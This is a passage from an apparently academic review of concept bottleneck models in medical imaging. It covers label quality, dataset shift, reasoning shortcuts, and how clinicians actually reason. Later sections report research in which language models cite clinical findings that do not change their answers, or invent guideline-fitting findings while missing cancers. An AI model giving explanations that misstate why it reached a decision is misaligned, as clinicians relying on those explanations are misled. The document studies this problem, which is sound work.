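Schmalwasser and colleagues looked for problems that accuracy doesn't reveal by using synthetic images whose true concepts they knew. The images showed objects such as a red striped square, with 36 combinations of shape, colour and texture to identify. They call a set of concept scores faithful if it predicts the true concepts as well as possible on the images the model has to classify. This is closer to what earlier sections called concept accuracy than to faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

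Two heads classified the objects. One learned from the model's own scores and could adapt to their faults, while the other used a fixed rule that correctly maps true concepts to objects.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained head | Fixed correct head |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
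| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

A developer who looked only at the trained head would rate all six models as nearly perfect. With Grounding DINO's labels, the fixed head did little better than guessing (2.8%), because the detector often failed to find the concepts. Concept accuracy was still 85%, because most concepts are absent from any one object, so "absent" is usually the right answer.

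### A shift between datasets

In the second row of the table, the labels were correct but came from images that looked different. The encoder scored 98% on the abstract patterns it had learned from and 77% on the objects. Schmalwasser and colleagues limit this kind of loss with a bound from earlier work on transferring models between datasets:

$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d} + \Omega + \lambda.$$

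Here $J_{\text{aux}}$ is the average error of the concept scores on the borrowed dataset and $J_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the images that matter. The term $\Omega$ allows for limited sample sizes, and $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best single rule for both datasets. The divergence $\hat{d}$ measures how different the datasets look to the network. To estimate it, a developer trains a classifier to tell which dataset an image came from. If the classifier is wrong a share $\epsilon$ of the time, then

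$$\hat{d} \approx 2(1 - 2\epsilon).$$

A classifier that can only guess gives a divergence of 0, and a perfect one gives 2. The bound is a weak guarantee. If the classifier errs on 10% of images, $\hat{d}$ is 1.6 and the bound allows 0.8 of extra error, when the maximum possible error is 1. The divergence is more useful for ranking datasets. Its correlation with the actual loss was above 0.9 for the synthetic objects, and above 0.85 when Schmalwasser and colleagues transferred concepts between bird photographs and a general image collection. A hospital could compute the divergence between Derm7pt and its own photographs without labelling any findings.

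This measure has two problems with skin images. The classifier might separate two collections by their cameras or image borders, which may not affect how well an encoder detects a veil. The measure also assumes that $\lambda$ is negligible, meaning that both collections define a finding the same way. If the dermatologists who labeled one collection called faint bluish areas veils and those who labeled the other did not, $\lambda$ would be large, and comparing the images alone could not reveal it.

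### Why consistent mistakes do more harm

Labelling the hospital's own images by machine avoids the shift but introduces wrong labels. In the table, a model trained with 25% random label noise still scored 98% of concepts correctly, while one trained on CLIP's labels scored 56%. Wrong labels do more harm when they follow a pattern that the encoder can learn.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 lesions, 200 have a veil, and two labellers each get 100 lesions wrong. The first makes mistakes at random, missing 20 veils and reporting 80 that aren't there. Whatever else a lesion looks like, it is then labelled "veil" 90% of the time if it has one and 10% of the time if it doesn't. An encoder trained on these labels learns scores near 0.9 and 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies every lesion correctly. The second labeller finds all 200 veils but also labels 100 very dark lesions as having a veil when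 they don't. The encoder learns that very dark lesions have veils, and more images from the same labeller only reinforce the mistake.

Schmalwasser and colleagues state the condition for harmless mistakes as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c}_k(x) - c^*_k(x))\,f_j(x)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } j,$$

where $\tilde{c}_k$ is the machine's label for concept $k$, $c^*_k$ is the true one and $f_j(x)$ is the network's $j$-th internal number. When the condition holds, the encoder weights that best fit the machine's labels also best fit the true ones. The second labeller violates it for any internal number that responds to darkness. Strictly, the first labeller violates it slightly as well, because random mistakes pull the scores from 1 and 0 towards the middle, but they leave the lesions in the right order.

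They propose measuring both the average size of the labelling errors and how strongly the errors correlate with each of the network's internal numbers. The errors of all three machine labellers correlated significantly with these numbers, on the synthetic objects and on 50 bird attributes, while random errors did not.

The correlation can mislead when used alone. Its average was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, and Schmalwasser and colleagues prefer Grounding DINO as the labeller by this criterion. With the fixed correct head, the ranking is reversed, with Grounding DINO last at 4%, CLIP at 54% and DINOv3 first at 78%. Both measures also require true labels for a sample of images, so a hospital can't use them without asking an expert.

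### Machine-made labels in medicine

Vision-language models label some kinds of images much more accurately than others. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared these models' labels with human ones. Grounding DINO reached 97% precision and 90% recall for birds, but the best labeller for celebrity faces reached only 69% precision and 67% recall.

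Results for skin findings are mostly worse. *DermAgent* (2026) reports a test on 100 images that experts had labelled with 32 clinical concepts. GPT-4o had an average F1 of 29.56%, and the best system had 32.95%. On seven Derm7pt concepts, the best system reached 65.06%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer general models may do better. In *Derm1M* (2025), a vision-language model built for dermatology identified Derm7pt concepts with an AUROC of 0.688 without training on their labels. In *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026), two models designed for concept-based diagnosis reached 0.904 and 0.910 on the same collection, although the test set-ups may have differed.

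These figures measure the size of the errors but not their pattern. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (Narain, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), an intensive-care study, shows how a pattern can arise. The researchers built a model to identify acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, in the records of 1,953 patients. The language model Llama 3 read the patients' notes and answered yes or no for findings such as pneumonia and pancreatitis.

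The procedure is more likely to produce false findings in long summaries. The software splits each summary into chunks, asks the language model about each one, and marks the finding as present if any answer is yes. If the model wrongly answers yes for 5% of chunks, a one-chunk summary has a 5% chance of a false finding and a ten-chunk summary has a 40% chance. Patients with long summaries have probably been sicker, so false findings would be more common in severe cases, and severity also helps predict the diagnosis.

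Narain and colleagues report that the text concepts improved performance by 8 to 10%. They argue that these concepts are less prone to leakage because doctors wrote the notes independently of the study's diagnosis labels. But the expert who assigned those labels had read the patients' notes, and one of the text concepts was the language model's overall impression of whether the patient had the syndrome. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the language model recovering the diagnosis from the same notes the expert read, as with the chest X-ray reports discussed earlier.

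### What short lists and expert labels can fix

Developers have three partial remedies: sparse heads, which use few concepts for each diagnosis, short concept lists, and a modest number of expert labels.

Random concepts did well even when Schmalwasser et al. and Tapli et al. trained their heads with a penalty that favours sparse weights, although a sparse head is less able to reconstruct the network's representation. Even with a strict limit of five concepts per diagnosis, training could still select the five most useful out of thousands.

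Bad concept scores harm predictions more when the list of concepts is short, because the model has fewer ways to compensate for them. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three models that used machine-made labels. On celebrity faces, with 39 concepts, their concept AUROCs were only 0.62 to 0.68, but they predicted gender with an F1 of 0.98 or 0.99, better than a model with full human labels (0.96). On skin lesions, with seven concepts, their concept AUROCs were 0.50 to 0.57, and their F1 for malignancy was 0.43 to 0.57, against 0.68 with full expert labels. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of list length.

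Expert labels helped most. Debole and colleagues gave their own model expert labels for 340 skin images, 4.8% of the training set. The model spreads those labels to other images based on image similarity, measured with a pretrained network. It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates its own uncertainty. Concept AUROC rose to 0.88 or 0.92, depending on the pretrained network. An ordinary concept bottleneck reached 0.80 when trained on 340 labelled images and 0.91 when trained on the whole labelled set.

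However, the seven "concepts" in this test were types of lesion, and the type determines whether a lesion is malignant. The result shows that a few hundred expert labels can correct a model's scores for diagnoses, but findings such as veils and streaks might need more labels. The new model's scores also still mixed information about different concepts. On a scale where 1 means no mixing, the new model reached 0.28 to 0.33, the fully labelled bottleneck reached 0.28, and the models with machine-made labels reached at most 0.05.

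## Whether the step from findings to diagnosis is medical reasoning

Even if a model's concept scores are accurate, carry no hidden information and depend on the right evidence in the image, a clinician must still accept the step from those findings to the diagnosis (premise 4). A linear head's few weights are easy to read, but reading them may not show whether the step is medical reasoning. Clinicians may approve a rule that they don't follow themselves, and even a correct rule doesn't determine what its inputs mean.

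### What counts as medical reasoning

Specialists in medical education have no agreed definition of clinical reasoning, as Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) point out in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their working definition is a process of integrating and updating information from multiple sources over time to form, revise and justify a picture of the patient's problem and decide what to do next.

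The head of a concept bottleneck model does very little medical reasoning. It receives one list of findings, once, and computes one diagnosis. It can't compare today's X-ray with last year's, obtain another view, or have the image re-examined when the first diagnosis is implausible.

Designers who say that a model's step from findings to diagnosis is medical reasoning usually mean only that a doctor given the same findings would combine them in the same way. That could be the way textbooks describe or the way experienced doctors work. Textbooks mostly describe *analytic* reasoning, in which the doctor collects findings and applies a rule to them. Doctors also use rapid recognition, in which they see a lesion as a melanoma before they have named any finding. A concept bottleneck model has the analytic form because it is built to predict the findings first and then derive the diagnosis from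 them.

Asking doctors how they reached a diagnosis doesn't settle which kind of reasoning they used. Jiang and colleagues note that the tools teachers use to score trainees generally assume that what trainees write or say meaningfully reflects their reasoning. Experiments on doctors give reason to doubt this assumption.

### Recognition before findings

Medical students learn to check a suspicious mole with the ABCD rule: asymmetry, irregular borders, uneven colour and large diameter. *First prospective study of the recognition process of melanoma in dermatological practice* (2005) examined whether dermatologists work this way. In daily practice, 135 dermatologists recorded their immediate perceptions and intuitive diagnosis for 4,036 consecutive moles and melanomas that were surgically removed. The researchers looked for the perceptions that best explained the intuitive diagnoses and those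 that best predicted the final diagnoses.

The lesion's overall pattern, compared with common moles and with the patient's other moles, mainly explained the dermatologists' opinions. The ABCD criteria, alone or in combination, did not seem to play a major role. The dermatologists' ability to tell melanomas from harmless moles depended on the overall pattern, the "ugly duckling" sign (a mole that stands out from the patient's others) and knowing that the lesion had recently changed.

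The survey covered only lesions that someone had decided to remove, so it may not describe how dermatologists dismiss an obviously harmless mole. "Overall pattern" could also include asymmetry and colour, seen together rather than one at a time. The ugly duckling sign is harder to reduce to such features because it depends on the patient's other moles as well as the lesion itself. Gaudy-Marqueste (2017) studied the sign directly in *Ugly Duckling Sign as a Major Factor of Efficiency in Melanoma Detection*, using 2,089 images of moles from 80 patients, and concluded that comparing a patient's moles with one another is very important in diagnosing melanoma.

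A skin model that receives one photograph can't compare a mole with the patient's other moles (the ugly duckling sign) or with its earlier appearance (recent change), however good its concept list is. It could apply a textbook checklist perfectly and still leave out these two signs, which were among the three things that best distinguished melanomas for practising dermatologists.

Radiologists can also detect disease before they can describe it. In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016), radiologists saw each mammogram for half a second and rated it from 0 (certainly recall this patient) to 100 (certainly normal). The BWH Bulletin's *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in ‘Blink of an Eye’* (2016) reports that they had about 20 years' experience on average and picked out abnormal mammograms about 75% of the time.

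The researchers measured performance with $d'$, the difference between the average ratings of abnormal and normal images, in standard deviations. A $d'$ of 0 means performance at chance, and the radiologists scored about 1. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a radiologist with that score who saw one abnormal and one normal image would rate the abnormal one as more suspicious about 76% of the time. But when the radiologists had to mark the abnormality on an outline of the breast, they did no better than chance.

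Four experiments looked for the source of this signal.

- Pairing breasts from two different women made performance worse, but it stayed above chance, so the radiologists were not relying only on a difference between left and right.
- Radiologists could distinguish the healthy-looking breast of a woman with cancer in the other breast from the breasts of women without cancer, again at above-chance levels.
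- Removing the fine detail from the images lowered $d'$ from 1.06 to 0.26. Removing the coarse structure instead made no significant difference.
- Small patches without any lesion, each covering about an eighth of a breast, still gave a $d'$ of 0.33 to 0.40 when they came from a woman with cancer.

Breast density doesn't appear to explain the results, since other radiologists' density ratings were almost unrelated to the abnormality ratings.

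Concept lists for mammograms describe lesions by features such as shape and margin, so they can't include a signal that is present in tissue without a lesion. Evans and colleagues stress that nobody would base a diagnosis on a first glimpse, and their experiments don't measure how much that glimpse influences a radiologist who has time to search the image. But if a radiologist has a hunch, searches harder because of it and then reports an irregular mass, the report gives only part of the reason for the diagnosis.

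Suppose a concept-based model's encoder detects the same fine texture in healthy tissue and adds it to the score for "irregular margin". The model violates premise 2, but it uses information that experts can also use. A strict bottleneck limited to textbook findings would be easier to check but would work less like an expert. A hospital may sensibly prefer the strict model, but the developer can then claim only that it follows the textbook.

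### Findings that follow the diagnosis

A bottleneck model infers the diagnosis from the findings, but a tentative diagnosis also influences which findings doctors identify, as LeBlanc (2000) found in the doctoral thesis *The Influence of a Tentative Diagnosis on the Identification of Features*. Twenty medical students and 20 family-medicine residents (doctors still in specialist training) viewed eight head-and-shoulder photographs from textbooks and clinicians' slide collections, each a classic illustration of a disease. Each photograph came with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, which was correct for half of the photographs and wrong but plausible for the others. Participants then listed every clinically important feature they could see.

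Two experienced internists agreed beforehand on which features of the correct disease each photograph showed. They also listed features of the wrong disease that someone might mistakenly report. The table gives the share of each list that participants reported.

| Features reported | Correct diagnosis suggested | Wrong diagnosis suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Residents, correct disease | 52.7% | 40.0% |
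| Residents, wrong disease | 8.4% | 23.8% |
| Students, correct disease | 49% | 35% |
| Students, wrong disease | 5.7% | 26.5% |

A wrong suggestion made participants miss real features and report ones that were not there. Some students described a man's tan as jaundice, although the whites of his eyes were not yellow. Four features were easy to misread, such as the round face typical of Cushing's disease, which can be mistaken for swelling caused by fluid. Residents misidentified these features 2.5% of the time after a correct suggestion and 45% of the time after a wrong one.

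The residents were no more resistant than the students, but they were not yet experts. LeBlanc describes an earlier study by Hatala and colleagues that found the same effect in cardiologists reading electrocardiograms. In further experiments, LeBlanc made the suggested diagnosis less credible or offered a competing one afterwards. Both changes had a large effect on the final diagnosis and a relatively small one on the features reported. Leblanc, Brooks and Norman (2002) presented on the subject at a medical education conference in *Believing is seeing*.

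People may overlook even an obvious feature until someone names it. In *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance*, experts' and students' diagnostic accuracy rose by about 20% when researchers described the key features in words, although the photographs showed those features clearly.

In *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992) found a similar effect among radiologists. They paired ambiguous chest X-rays of young children with invented case histories that suggested either a healthy child or bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the small airways. The histories changed the radiologists' ratings of the individual findings as well as of the disease.

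Norman and colleagues argue that some of this influence is good practice. A heart can look enlarged because the patient was turned at an angle, and a radiologist needs the wider context to decide whether the enlargement is real. But the influence can also hide evidence that doesn't fit the expected diagnosis.

These doctors behaved a little like the lookup-table encoder, which decides on a diagnosis first and then produces findings to match. But the photographs still constrained them. Even after a wrong suggestion, the residents reported a larger share of the real features than of the false ones. A model whose findings lean towards its diagnosis might therefore resemble a doctor more closely than one whose findings don't, but it would be less useful as a second opinion, because checking a diagnosis requires findings that don't already assume it.

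### How far experts agree on the findings

A rule from findings to diagnosis also assumes that clinicians mean the same thing by each finding. In their first experiment, Norman and colleagues gave three leading paediatric radiologists 50 chest X-rays without case histories and asked them to look for the five signs of bronchiolitis. Half of the X-rays came from children with the disease. The radiologists read the set twice, a week apart.

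The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The table covers four of the signs.

| Finding | Between radiologists | Same radiologist, a week apart |
|---|---|---|
| Overinflated lungs | 0.48 | 0.56 to 0.65 |
| Thickened airway walls | 0.35 | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| Streaks around the centre of the lungs | 0.28 | 0.32 to 0.67 |
| Collapse of part of a lung | 0.41 | 0.47 to 0.57 |

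A kappa of 0.28 indicates weak agreement. If two radiologists each reported a finding as present in 40% of X-rays, they would agree on 52% of the X-rays by chance, and on only about 65% with a kappa of 0.28. The radiologists in this experiment were reading subtle signs of one childhood illness, so agreement would probably be much better on an obvious finding such as a large effusion.

Breast imaging has a standard vocabulary, BI-RADS, which defines terms for the shape, margin and other features of a lesion and sorts cases into risk categories. Readers still differ in how they apply it. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) say disagreement between observers is one reason concept labels in medical datasets are often noisy or incomplete. The fractional labels that Ali and colleagues used for lung nodules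 preserve such disagreement. Harmanani, Long and colleagues add that the risk category may reflect a clinician's concern about subtle cues even when each feature looks benign on its own. Evans and colleagues observed something similar.

Disagreement about one finding can reverse a diagnosis. If a rule diagnoses melanoma at three points and two dermatologists disagree about whether a one-point finding is present, the rule can give melanoma based on one dermatologist's findings but not the other's. A model trained on the first dermatologist's labels learns that person's threshold for calling the finding present. The second dermatologist may then reject the model's diagnosis despite agreeing with every weight it uses to combine findings into a diagnosis.

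### A correct rule with the wrong inputs

The seven-point checklist for melanoma is a good test case because clinicians designed it and its scoring rule is explicit. Three major criteria score two points each: an atypical pigment network, a blue-white veil and an atypical vascular pattern. Four minor criteria score one point each: irregular streaks, irregular pigmentation, irregular dots and globules, and regression structures. A total of three or more suggests melanoma.

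Suppose a developer builds this checklist into the head of a model, so that nobody could object to the rule, but the encoder's "streaks" output detects regression and its "regression" output detects streaks. A lesion with a veil and regression should score 2 + 1 = 3. The model displays "veil, streaks" and also gets 3. Because both swapped findings are worth one point, the total is correct for every possible lesion.

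Testing against diagnoses could not reveal the swap at any hospital, because the rule treats the four minor criteria as interchangeable, and likewise the three major ones. The names can therefore be assigned in 4! × 3! = 144 ways that leave every total unchanged, and only one is correct.

An encoder has even more freedom if only the final diagnosis has to be right. Seven yes-or-no findings have 128 combinations, of which 14 score below three points and 114 score three or more. An encoder could replace any of the 114 with any other without changing the diagnosis.

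A model can satisfy its rules and give correct answers even though its concepts don't have their intended meanings. Researchers who combine neural networks with logical rules call this a *reasoning shortcut*. Marconato and colleagues analysed the problem in 2023 for models with fixed rules. In a standard example, a self-driving car confuses pedestrians with red lights but still stops when it should, because the rule is to stop for either.

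In 2025, Bortolotti and colleagues extended the analysis to models that learn the rule as well as the concepts, which can go wrong in more ways. If the checklist's weights are learned, the encoder can swap a major criterion with a minor one and the head can swap their weights to match. All 7! = 5,040 arrangements of the names then allow perfect diagnoses. Fixing the clinical rule cuts these to 144, so the rule constrains the concepts but is far from determining them.

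Labels for the individual findings can remove the remaining ambiguity. Training on correct labels for streaks and regression would penalize a model for swapping them, though only on lesions that have just one of the two. A second task in which streaks and regression count differently would also expose the swap. The risk of a swap is greatest for models with few expert labels.

The checklist also can't justify a claim that the model reasons like a dermatologist. In the 2005 survey, dermatologists' opinions depended mostly on overall pattern and comparison with other moles. A model that applied the seven-point checklist to seven well-grounded findings would satisfy premise 4, because dermatologists would accept the rule, but it would still reach its diagnosis differently from most of them.

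### Checking a model against critical symptoms

Developers can build clinical rules into the head, as Rafferty and colleagues did with their noisy-OR model, or check a finished model against those rules. Sonna and Grastien (2026) take the second approach in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, using *abductive explanations*. An abductive explanation is a set of a patient's features that guarantees the model's decision, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal, meaning that removing any feature would break the guarantee.

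They compare these explanations with *critical* symptoms, a combination that is enough by itself for a clinician to diagnose the disease. Their strict test passes a model's diagnosis only if every abductive explanation for it contains the critical combination. To find a counterexample, their program leaves out the critical symptoms and checks whether the remaining features still guarantee the diagnosis.

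This test can reject a model that follows clinical rules exactly. Suppose a model applies the seven-point checklist to a lesion with an atypical network, a veil and regression. The lesion scores five points, but any two of these findings are enough to reach the required three, so each of the three possible pairs is an explanation. If dermatologists regard veil with regression as the critical combination, the other two explanations each omit part of it, and the strict test rejects the checklist itself. Sonna and Grastien recognise this problem and propose a looser test, which requires only one explanation to contain the critical combination.

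They applied the strict test to simple classifiers trained on tables of patient data. On breast tumours, the best classifier passed for only about 14% of critical cases. On heart disease, the best failed for fewer than 6% and the worst failed for about 14%. All the classifiers diagnosed every critical case correctly, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished them.

However, Sonna and Grastien found the critical combinations by searching the training data for those that occurred only in patients with a positive diagnosis, rather than getting them from clinicians, and they say that such rules need clinical validation. The breast rule, for example, treats few concave points on the cell nuclei, together with low texture, as sufficient for cancer, although irregular, indented nuclei are typical of malignant cells. The dataset has 357 benign and 212 malignant tumours, and Sonna and Grastien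 count 357 positive cases. The rule therefore probably identifies benign tumours, and the 14% measures agreement with a pattern in the data that no clinician would use to diagnose cancer.

The method would suit the head of a concept bottleneck model. It shows exactly which findings guarantee a diagnosis, so a clinician could look for combinations that should never be enough. But like the weights, this account relies on the findings' names, so it would be the same for a model whose "streaks" concept detected regression and whose "regression" concept detected streaks.

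### Giving the guideline to a language model

Harmanani and colleagues argue that a list of findings is too thin to capture clinical reasoning, because it doesn't show how the findings relate to one another or to a guideline. Their system for breast images, MedCBR, adds a language model that reads the BI-RADS guideline and writes a step-by-step justification. It works as follows:

$$\hat{y} = q(h), \qquad \hat{c} = g(h), \qquad \mathcal{E} = \mathcal{R}(\hat{y}, \hat{c}, \mathcal{G}).$$

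An image encoder turns the image into a vector $h$. A classifier $q$ computes the diagnosis from $h$, while another classifier $g$ computes the concept scores. The language model $\mathcal{R}$ then receives the diagnosis, the concepts and the guideline text $\mathcal{G}$, with instructions to explain how each concept contributes to the decision and to check the reasoning against the guideline.

However, MedCBR's classifier computes the diagnosis directly from $h$, without using the concepts, so MedCBR fails premise 1. The concepts and the diagnosis share an encoder, so they may well depend on related features of the image. But the language model has to justify a diagnosis the classifier has already made, and its explanation presents that diagnosis as if it were derived from the concepts.

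Harmanani and colleagues also tested a version of MedCBR with a bottleneck between the image and the diagnosis. Its AUROC was 0.920 on ultrasound images, against 0.942 for MedCBR, and 0.831 on mammograms, against 0.840. On bird photographs the loss was much larger, with accuracy falling from 86.1% to 72.9%. For the breast images, satisfying premise 1 would therefore have lowered AUROC by about two points at most.

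A radiologist who did not know the true diagnoses scored the written explanations for 20 cases on whether they interpreted each finding correctly, combined findings coherently and assigned the right BI-RADS category for the findings they described. The table compares MedCBR with two vision-language models that received the image and the guideline but no concept scores. Each cell gives the ultrasound result first and the mammogram result second.

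| System | Cancers detected | Findings interpreted correctly | Category follows guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 35%, 45% | 100%, 100% | 99%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 30%, 42% | 100%, 100% | 98%, 90% |
| MedCBR | 82.5%, 78.7% | 95.4%, 95.2% | 86%, 80% |

The two models with almost perfect explanations missed more than half of the cancers. Harmanani and colleagues suggest that such models mention whichever findings make the simplest explanation, even if the image doesn't support them, and so avoid having to reconcile conflicting evidence. An invented finding that fits the guideline scores better than a real one that complicates it. Only 20 cases were scored, so small differences between systems mean little, but the gap between these models' explanations and their cancer detection is too large to dismiss. A high score for following a guideline is evidence that a model can apply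 the guideline to the findings it reports, which the patient may not have.

MedCBR's more accurate diagnoses don't show that its explanations are medical reasoning either. In one case, a radiologist had rated a cancer as probably benign, while MedCBR argued coherently for the highest category of suspicion. Harmanani and colleagues present this as reasoning that matched the pathology more closely. But the language model had received the classifier's predicted probability of cancer before writing its argument. The case shows good classification, but not what the language model would have concluded from the findings alone.

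Some evidence suggests that the language model does more than justify the answer it receives. On bird photographs, it sometimes flagged conflicts between the predicted attributes and the field guide. Such comments could warn a clinician, even though they can't change the classifier's diagnosis.

### Cited concepts that do not change the answer

In other systems the language model makes the diagnosis itself and lists the clinical findings behind it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested whether those findings affect the diagnosis. They gave six language models 150 questions based on the US medical licensing examination and had each model name the key clinical concepts behind its answer. They then removed the cited concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the removed concepts.

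One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini chose an answer that fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited the baby's unusual facial features and heart defect among its reasons. Removing the heart defect from the question changed the answer, but removing the facial features didn't. Two other cited concepts, "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", also counted as affecting the answer. These are conclusions rather than findings in the baby, so it isn't clear what removing them from the question involved.

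The figure of 23.3% could be too high or too low. It could be too high because language models sometimes change their answers even when the question stays the same. When Bolla and colleagues repeated each question ten times without removing any concepts, OpenBioLLM gave its usual answer in only 73% of runs. Removing a concept changed its answer 28% of the time, which is about what ordinary inconsistency would produce. MedGemma gave its usual answer in 96% of runs, and removing a concept changed its answer 23% of the time, so most of its changes probably do come from the missing concepts.

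The figure could be too low because several findings may support the same answer. The lesion with an atypical network, a veil and regression has five points on the seven-point checklist. Removing only the network or only the veil leaves three points, and removing only regression leaves four. The diagnosis is the same in each case, so a model that applied the checklist exactly and cited all three findings would score zero on this test, even though its explanation would be completely faithful.

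Redundant evidence may also explain why cited concepts in the study affected correct answers less often than incorrect ones (21.2% against 39.8%). An easy case usually has several findings that point to the right diagnosis, so losing one shouldn't matter. Where a model is wrong, it may have rated two answers almost equally, so that any change to the question could switch its answer. Bolla and colleagues instead suspect that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards.

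Other results are harder to explain by redundancy. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts on average. Even the same model mostly cited different concepts when asked the same question again. Some of this difference comes from wording, since "cardiac anomalies" and "heart defect" may not count as a match. Still, if a doctor gave a different list of reasons for the same diagnosis every time, we would have little confidence that any of the lists was complete.

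Jiang and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, who deleted individual steps from the written reasoning of three commercial language models. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed, and removing a step improved the answer about as often as it made it worse. That study has the same limitation, because deleting one step doesn't show whether the step was useless or whether another step repeats it. Deleting all the findings that support a diagnosis at once would distinguish the two cases, because a model that reasons from those findings should then change its answer.

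Removing findings would reveal even less about MedCBR. Its classifier computes the diagnosis from the image, so deleting every finding from the language model's instructions would not change the diagnosis.

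## Correcting concept scores by hand as a test

Concept bottleneck models represent each finding as a number that a tester can overwrite. Overwriting it is a cleaner test of whether the model uses the finding than deleting the finding from a written question. If correcting a wrong score improves the diagnosis, the model must be using that score. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* lists this improvement as one of three common measures for judging these models, along with the accuracy of the diagnoses and of the concept scores.

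### From one correction to a curve

The tester needs images with known findings and diagnoses. For each image, the tester replaces one predicted score with the true value and recomputes the diagnosis, then replaces a second score, and so on until all are replaced. Plotting accuracy against the number of scores replaced gives an *intervention curve*. Usually software copies the true values from the dataset's labels, and no clinician takes part.

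In the earlier skin-lesion example, scores of 0.9 for the veil, 0.2 for streaks and 0.6 for regression gave a melanoma probability of 0.65. Suppose the lesion is a melanoma that really has a veil and streaks but no regression. Correcting regression to 0 lowers the probability to 0.50, then correcting streaks to 1 raises it to 0.69, and finally correcting the veil to 1 raises it to 0.73. Together the three corrections improve the prediction, although the first one made it worse.

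Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the idea into a single number, *intervenability*, which is the average loss before correction minus the average loss after it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{c'\sim\pi}\big[L_y(f(g(x)),\,y) - L_y(f(c'),\,y)\big].$$

Here $c'$ is the edited list of scores, and $\pi$ is the rule for choosing which scores to replace and with what values. With cross-entropy as the loss, correcting all three findings in the lesion example gives 0.44 − 0.31, or about 0.12. Correcting only regression gives about −0.26.

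Some studies set a score to zero for every patient instead of correcting it. In the example, zeroing the veil score lowers the melanoma probability from 0.65 to 0.23, which shows how much the head relies on that score. If a model uses its concepts, it should perform worse when a tester zeroes their scores and better when the tester corrects them. Zeroing takes less work because it needs no true labels.

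### The knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues introduced the test for modern bottleneck models. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten findings reduced the average error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on the severity scale from 0 to 3. They chose the order of corrections in advance by measuring, on separate validation images, how much correcting each finding alone reduced the error.

The independently trained model was slightly worse than the others with no corrections but the best once all ten scores had been replaced. This is expected, since its head had learned from true findings. A jointly trained model with very weak concept supervision ($\lambda = 0.01$) got slightly worse when given the true findings.

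Corrections also helped less when the head was a single linear layer, even though these models were about as accurate as the others before correction. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. One possible reason is that the knee grade isn't a simple weighted sum of the findings, which would limit a linear head even if every finding were scored correctly.

The knee labels probably make the gain look larger than it would be in a clinic. Radiologists had assessed bone spurs and sclerosis (hardened bone) only in participants who had at least grade 2 arthritis, on the original scale from 0 to 4, in one knee at some visit. For everyone else, the researchers entered zero. Eight of the ten concepts were labeled this way, so a "true" value above zero also indicates to the head that the participant reached grade 2 at some point. A radiologist who corrected a bone-spur score from one X-ray would not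 provide that information.

This problem is more extreme in the bird results, because the true attributes reveal the species. Koh and colleagues describe those results as optimistic.

### What a rising curve measures

At the right-hand end of the curve, every score has been replaced and the diagnosis is $f(c)$, so the calculation no longer uses the image $x$ or the encoder. This point therefore shows how well the head diagnoses from true findings. A head trained on true findings should do this well, so the curve is almost certain to rise towards that level whenever the encoder makes mistakes.

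The encoder does affect where the curve starts, but a worse encoder makes the model look more responsive to correction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head classifies about 85% of lesions correctly when given the true findings. With scores from an encoder that detects veils, streaks and regression, it classifies 80% correctly. With scores from an encoder that predicts the diagnosis first and then outputs textbook findings to match, it classifies 70% correctly. Correcting every score improves the first model by 5 points and the second by 15, so the second looks three times as responsive.

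A study of suspected appendicitis comes close to this situation. Marcinkevičs, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and intervenable ultrasonography-based machine learning models for pediatric appendicitis*, trained models on 1,709 ultrasound images from 579 children. The nine concepts included free fluid in the abdomen and inflamed tissue around the appendix. One model used a single image per child, and others combined several images.

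The single-image encoder could barely detect the findings. Its AUROCs for the nine concepts ran from 0.39 to 0.63, and only three were significantly better than chance. Yet correcting its scores raised the AUROC for diagnosing appendicitis from about 0.64 to about 0.85, roughly the level that the better encoders reached after correction. In predicting whether a child would have surgery, the single-image model overtook the others after correction.

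Koh and colleagues had not expected corrections to give meaningful results in a model with low concept accuracy. The appendicitis model improved anyway, perhaps because its encoder scored the training images much more accurately than new ones. The head would then have learned from nearly correct findings but received poor ones on new images.

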